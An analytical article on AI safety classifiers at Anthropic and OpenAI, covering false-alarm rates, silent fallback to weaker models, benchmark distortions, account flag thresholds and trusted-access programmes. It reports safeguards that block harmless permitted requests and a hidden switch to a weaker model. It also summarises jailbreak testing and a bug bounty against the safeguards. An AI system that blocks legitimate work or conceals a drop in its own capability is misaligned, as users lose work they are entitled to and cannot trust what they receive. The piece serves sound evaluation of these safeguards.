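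The September announcement also reports about 60% fewer interventions per session from the cybersecurity safeguards in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Elsewhere it describes this as 60% fewer false positives, but part of the drop came from new rules that allow Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, which Fable 5 could not do. If the new rules eliminated 400 of every 1,000 interventions, for example, and a better classifier eliminated another 200, the total would fall by 60%, but the classifier would have eliminated only a third of the 600 that the rules did not affect.

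### Fewer flags, but how many misses?

Neither announcement gives a hit rate for the old and new biology classifiers, so an 85% fall in fallbacks could come from better recognition or simply from a more lenient boundary. In the running example, raising the threshold from 0.73 to 1.81 also cuts false alarms by 85%, from 23% to 3.5% of harmless messages, but it raises the share of harmful messages missed from 1% to 12%.

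Anthropic says that the new biology classifier became better at telling harmless requests from dual-use ones, and the weeks of rewriting and retraining make this plausible. But the company's diagram shows only a boundary moving to the right, and raising the threshold alone would produce the same picture.

For cybersecurity there is more evidence about misses. At launch, an outside partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of the partner's harmful single-message requests, with or without any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. A bug bounty of over 1,000 hours produced no universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a whole class of harmful behaviour, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the safeguards before and after the June change and considered both versions extremely strong.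 These results make it unlikely that the classifiers missed a large share of simple attacks. But the launch post does not include the number of requests the partner tried, so readers cannot calculate an upper limit on the miss rate.

A better comparison would run both versions of a classifier on the same requests, labeled under the same rules. It would report results separately for harmless school questions, professional research and dangerous requests. If the rules had changed, the company could count separately the requests whose labels changed and those the classifier had learned to judge better.

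According to Anthropic's help page, false positive rates in September were lowest for biology, distillation and frontier model development. The company charges for requests it blocks before any output in those categories, but not in cybersecurity. Anthropic presumably counts blocking a virologist's harmless question as correct, because virology is still within scope, and the virologist is still charged for the request.

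### Testing a model that sometimes switches

When a block made Fable 5 fall back to Opus 4.8, independent testers had to decide whether to count Opus 4.8's answer. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this happened on about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's main index, mostly science questions, and that Artificial Analysis published a score combining both models' answers. Vals AI published two sets of results, one that included Opus 4.8's answers and one that counted each block as a failure.

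These two methods produced the GPQA Diamond scores of 93% and 56% mentioned earlier. The safeguards were on in both cases, so the gap comes from what happens after a block. To produce that gap, Opus 4.8 must have answered 38% of the questions correctly, so the classifiers blocked at least that many. A user with the fallback would hardly have noticed a loss of accuracy, but without it they would have got no answer to any of the blocked questions. On the overall Vals index, the two methods gave much closer scores, 75.1% and 74.9%.

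About 35% of the long tasks in Agents' Last Exam triggered blocks. Claude Code recorded each switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 in a separate log, so testers who read only the answers could mistake Opus 4.8's work for Fable 5's. The ARC Prize Foundation declined to run its verified tests because the 30-day data retention would have exposed its private questions.

Comparing Fable with Mythos shows the effect of safeguards more clearly, because they are the same model with different safeguards. On the programming test Terminal-Bench 4.0, Anthropic reports 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 60.9% for Mythos 5.1. For the next versions, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on a test of scientific research, and attributes the gap to tasks where the safeguards intervened. These are different tests, so the smaller gap does not prove that the safeguards improved. The scores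 are also averages, so someone whose tasks all trigger the classifier would see a much larger drop.

### Was it right to launch so broadly?

Anthropic defends the broad classifier mainly by arguing that it would otherwise have had to keep Fable 5 from everyone for weeks or months while the classifiers improved. It thought launching without strong biology safeguards could have been catastrophic. The broad classifier let programmers and most other users have the model in June, while biologists got answers from Opus 4.8, which they could have had anyway.

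This is a strong defence when the fallback works, because a false alarm then leaves a user roughly where they were before the launch, and its cost in the threshold formula is small. But the fallback did not always work smoothly. In the anonymous test, blocked requests returned error messages with no answer, and its author warned that one such error could halt a larger automated job. The Next Web also reports sessions that stopped partway through a task. Developers who use the API, the interface for calling the model from their own software, have to set up the fallback themselves. In Anthropic's apps, a switch to the fallback lasts for the rest of the conversation unless the user changes it back, in which case the original message may trigger the classifier again.

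Critics of the hidden safeguard had a different complaint, which better accuracy would not have resolved. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert objected that a model that becomes less intelligent without notice is itself misaligned. Others worried that the safeguard would harm academic research and benchmarking. Willison welcomed the visible fallback but wanted Anthropic to drop the restrictions on AI development entirely.

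The broad biology block is easier to defend than the other two measures. The possible harm was extreme, and the company announced the block and narrowed the rules within two months. The hidden safeguard made false alarms more harmful by concealing them, and the June cybersecurity classifier caused new false alarms to stop something that weaker models could already do. Even for biology, the defence depends on dangerous requests still being caught after August, which the published percentages do not establish.

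### OpenAI's slower route to a block

OpenAI handles suspicious requests differently. Its help page describes an extra automated check that some GPT-5.6 models have for certain requests about cybersecurity or biology. If the reply passes, it continues as normal. If not, the user gets a notice that the content can't be shown. While the user waits for the check, OpenAI may offer a retry on GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model, but the system switches only if the user chooses it.

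When the second check corrects a false alarm from the first, the user loses only time. Anthropic's fallback gives a faster answer from a weaker model, which suits someone with a simple question, but a researcher who needs the stronger model might well prefer to wait for the second check.

OpenAI also counts flags across an account. After many apparently risky requests, the extra check may temporarily run on everything the user sends to the affected models, including requests unrelated to cybersecurity or biology. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, developers whose traffic passes certain thresholds can temporarily lose access to its most cyber-capable models. If a company has not given each user a separate identifier, the whole company may lose access. Developers can appeal before the seven-day limit ends.

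Counting flags helps to catch a persistent attacker, but it also magnifies differences in false alarm rates between harmless users. Suppose a system restricts any account with at least five flags in 100 messages, and errors on different messages are independent. In the running example, a harmless user has a 0.3% chance of restriction if all their messages are familiar and a 96% chance if all are unfamiliar. A ninefold difference in the false alarm rate per message becomes a nearly 300-fold difference in the chance of restriction. OpenAI does not publish its thresholds, and human review before it restricts an individual user should prevent some of these mistakes.

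### When the text is the same

Retraining cannot separate two requests with identical wording. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from a programmer who plans to fix them or an attacker who plans to exploit them. If both groups send the same text, their scores are the same and d′ is zero. The system needs other information to tell them apart, such as who is asking.

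OpenAI began its trusted access pilot in February 2026 with GPT-5.3-Codex. By November it had two levels of approval for cybersecurity work. The first, Daybreak Blue, applies to a specific person or service, model and project. The second, Daybreak Red, is for specialist models and requires separate approval. Researchers at approved organisations may also apply for access for biological work. Approval reduces friction from safeguards but doesn't remove all of them, and businesses can't pass their access on to customers.

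Anthropic has separate programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Approved life scientists can use a Mythos model with safeguards designed for professional research, while its other safeguards stay on. Anthropic developed the life sciences programme with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by September. At that time, Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations. By November, both programmes offered Mythos 5.2, and security teams could also apply for fewer restrictions on several Opus and Sonnet models.

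Approval reduces false alarms only if the classifier takes it into account. In April, some users reported that their approved cybersecurity exemptions did not work when they connected to Claude through the API. OpenAI also excludes independent biologists by requiring an approved organisation, though individual security professionals can apply to its cybersecurity programme. Neither company's description of its programme gives the false alarm rate for approved users, so a laboratory that applies cannot know how many fewer blocks to expect.
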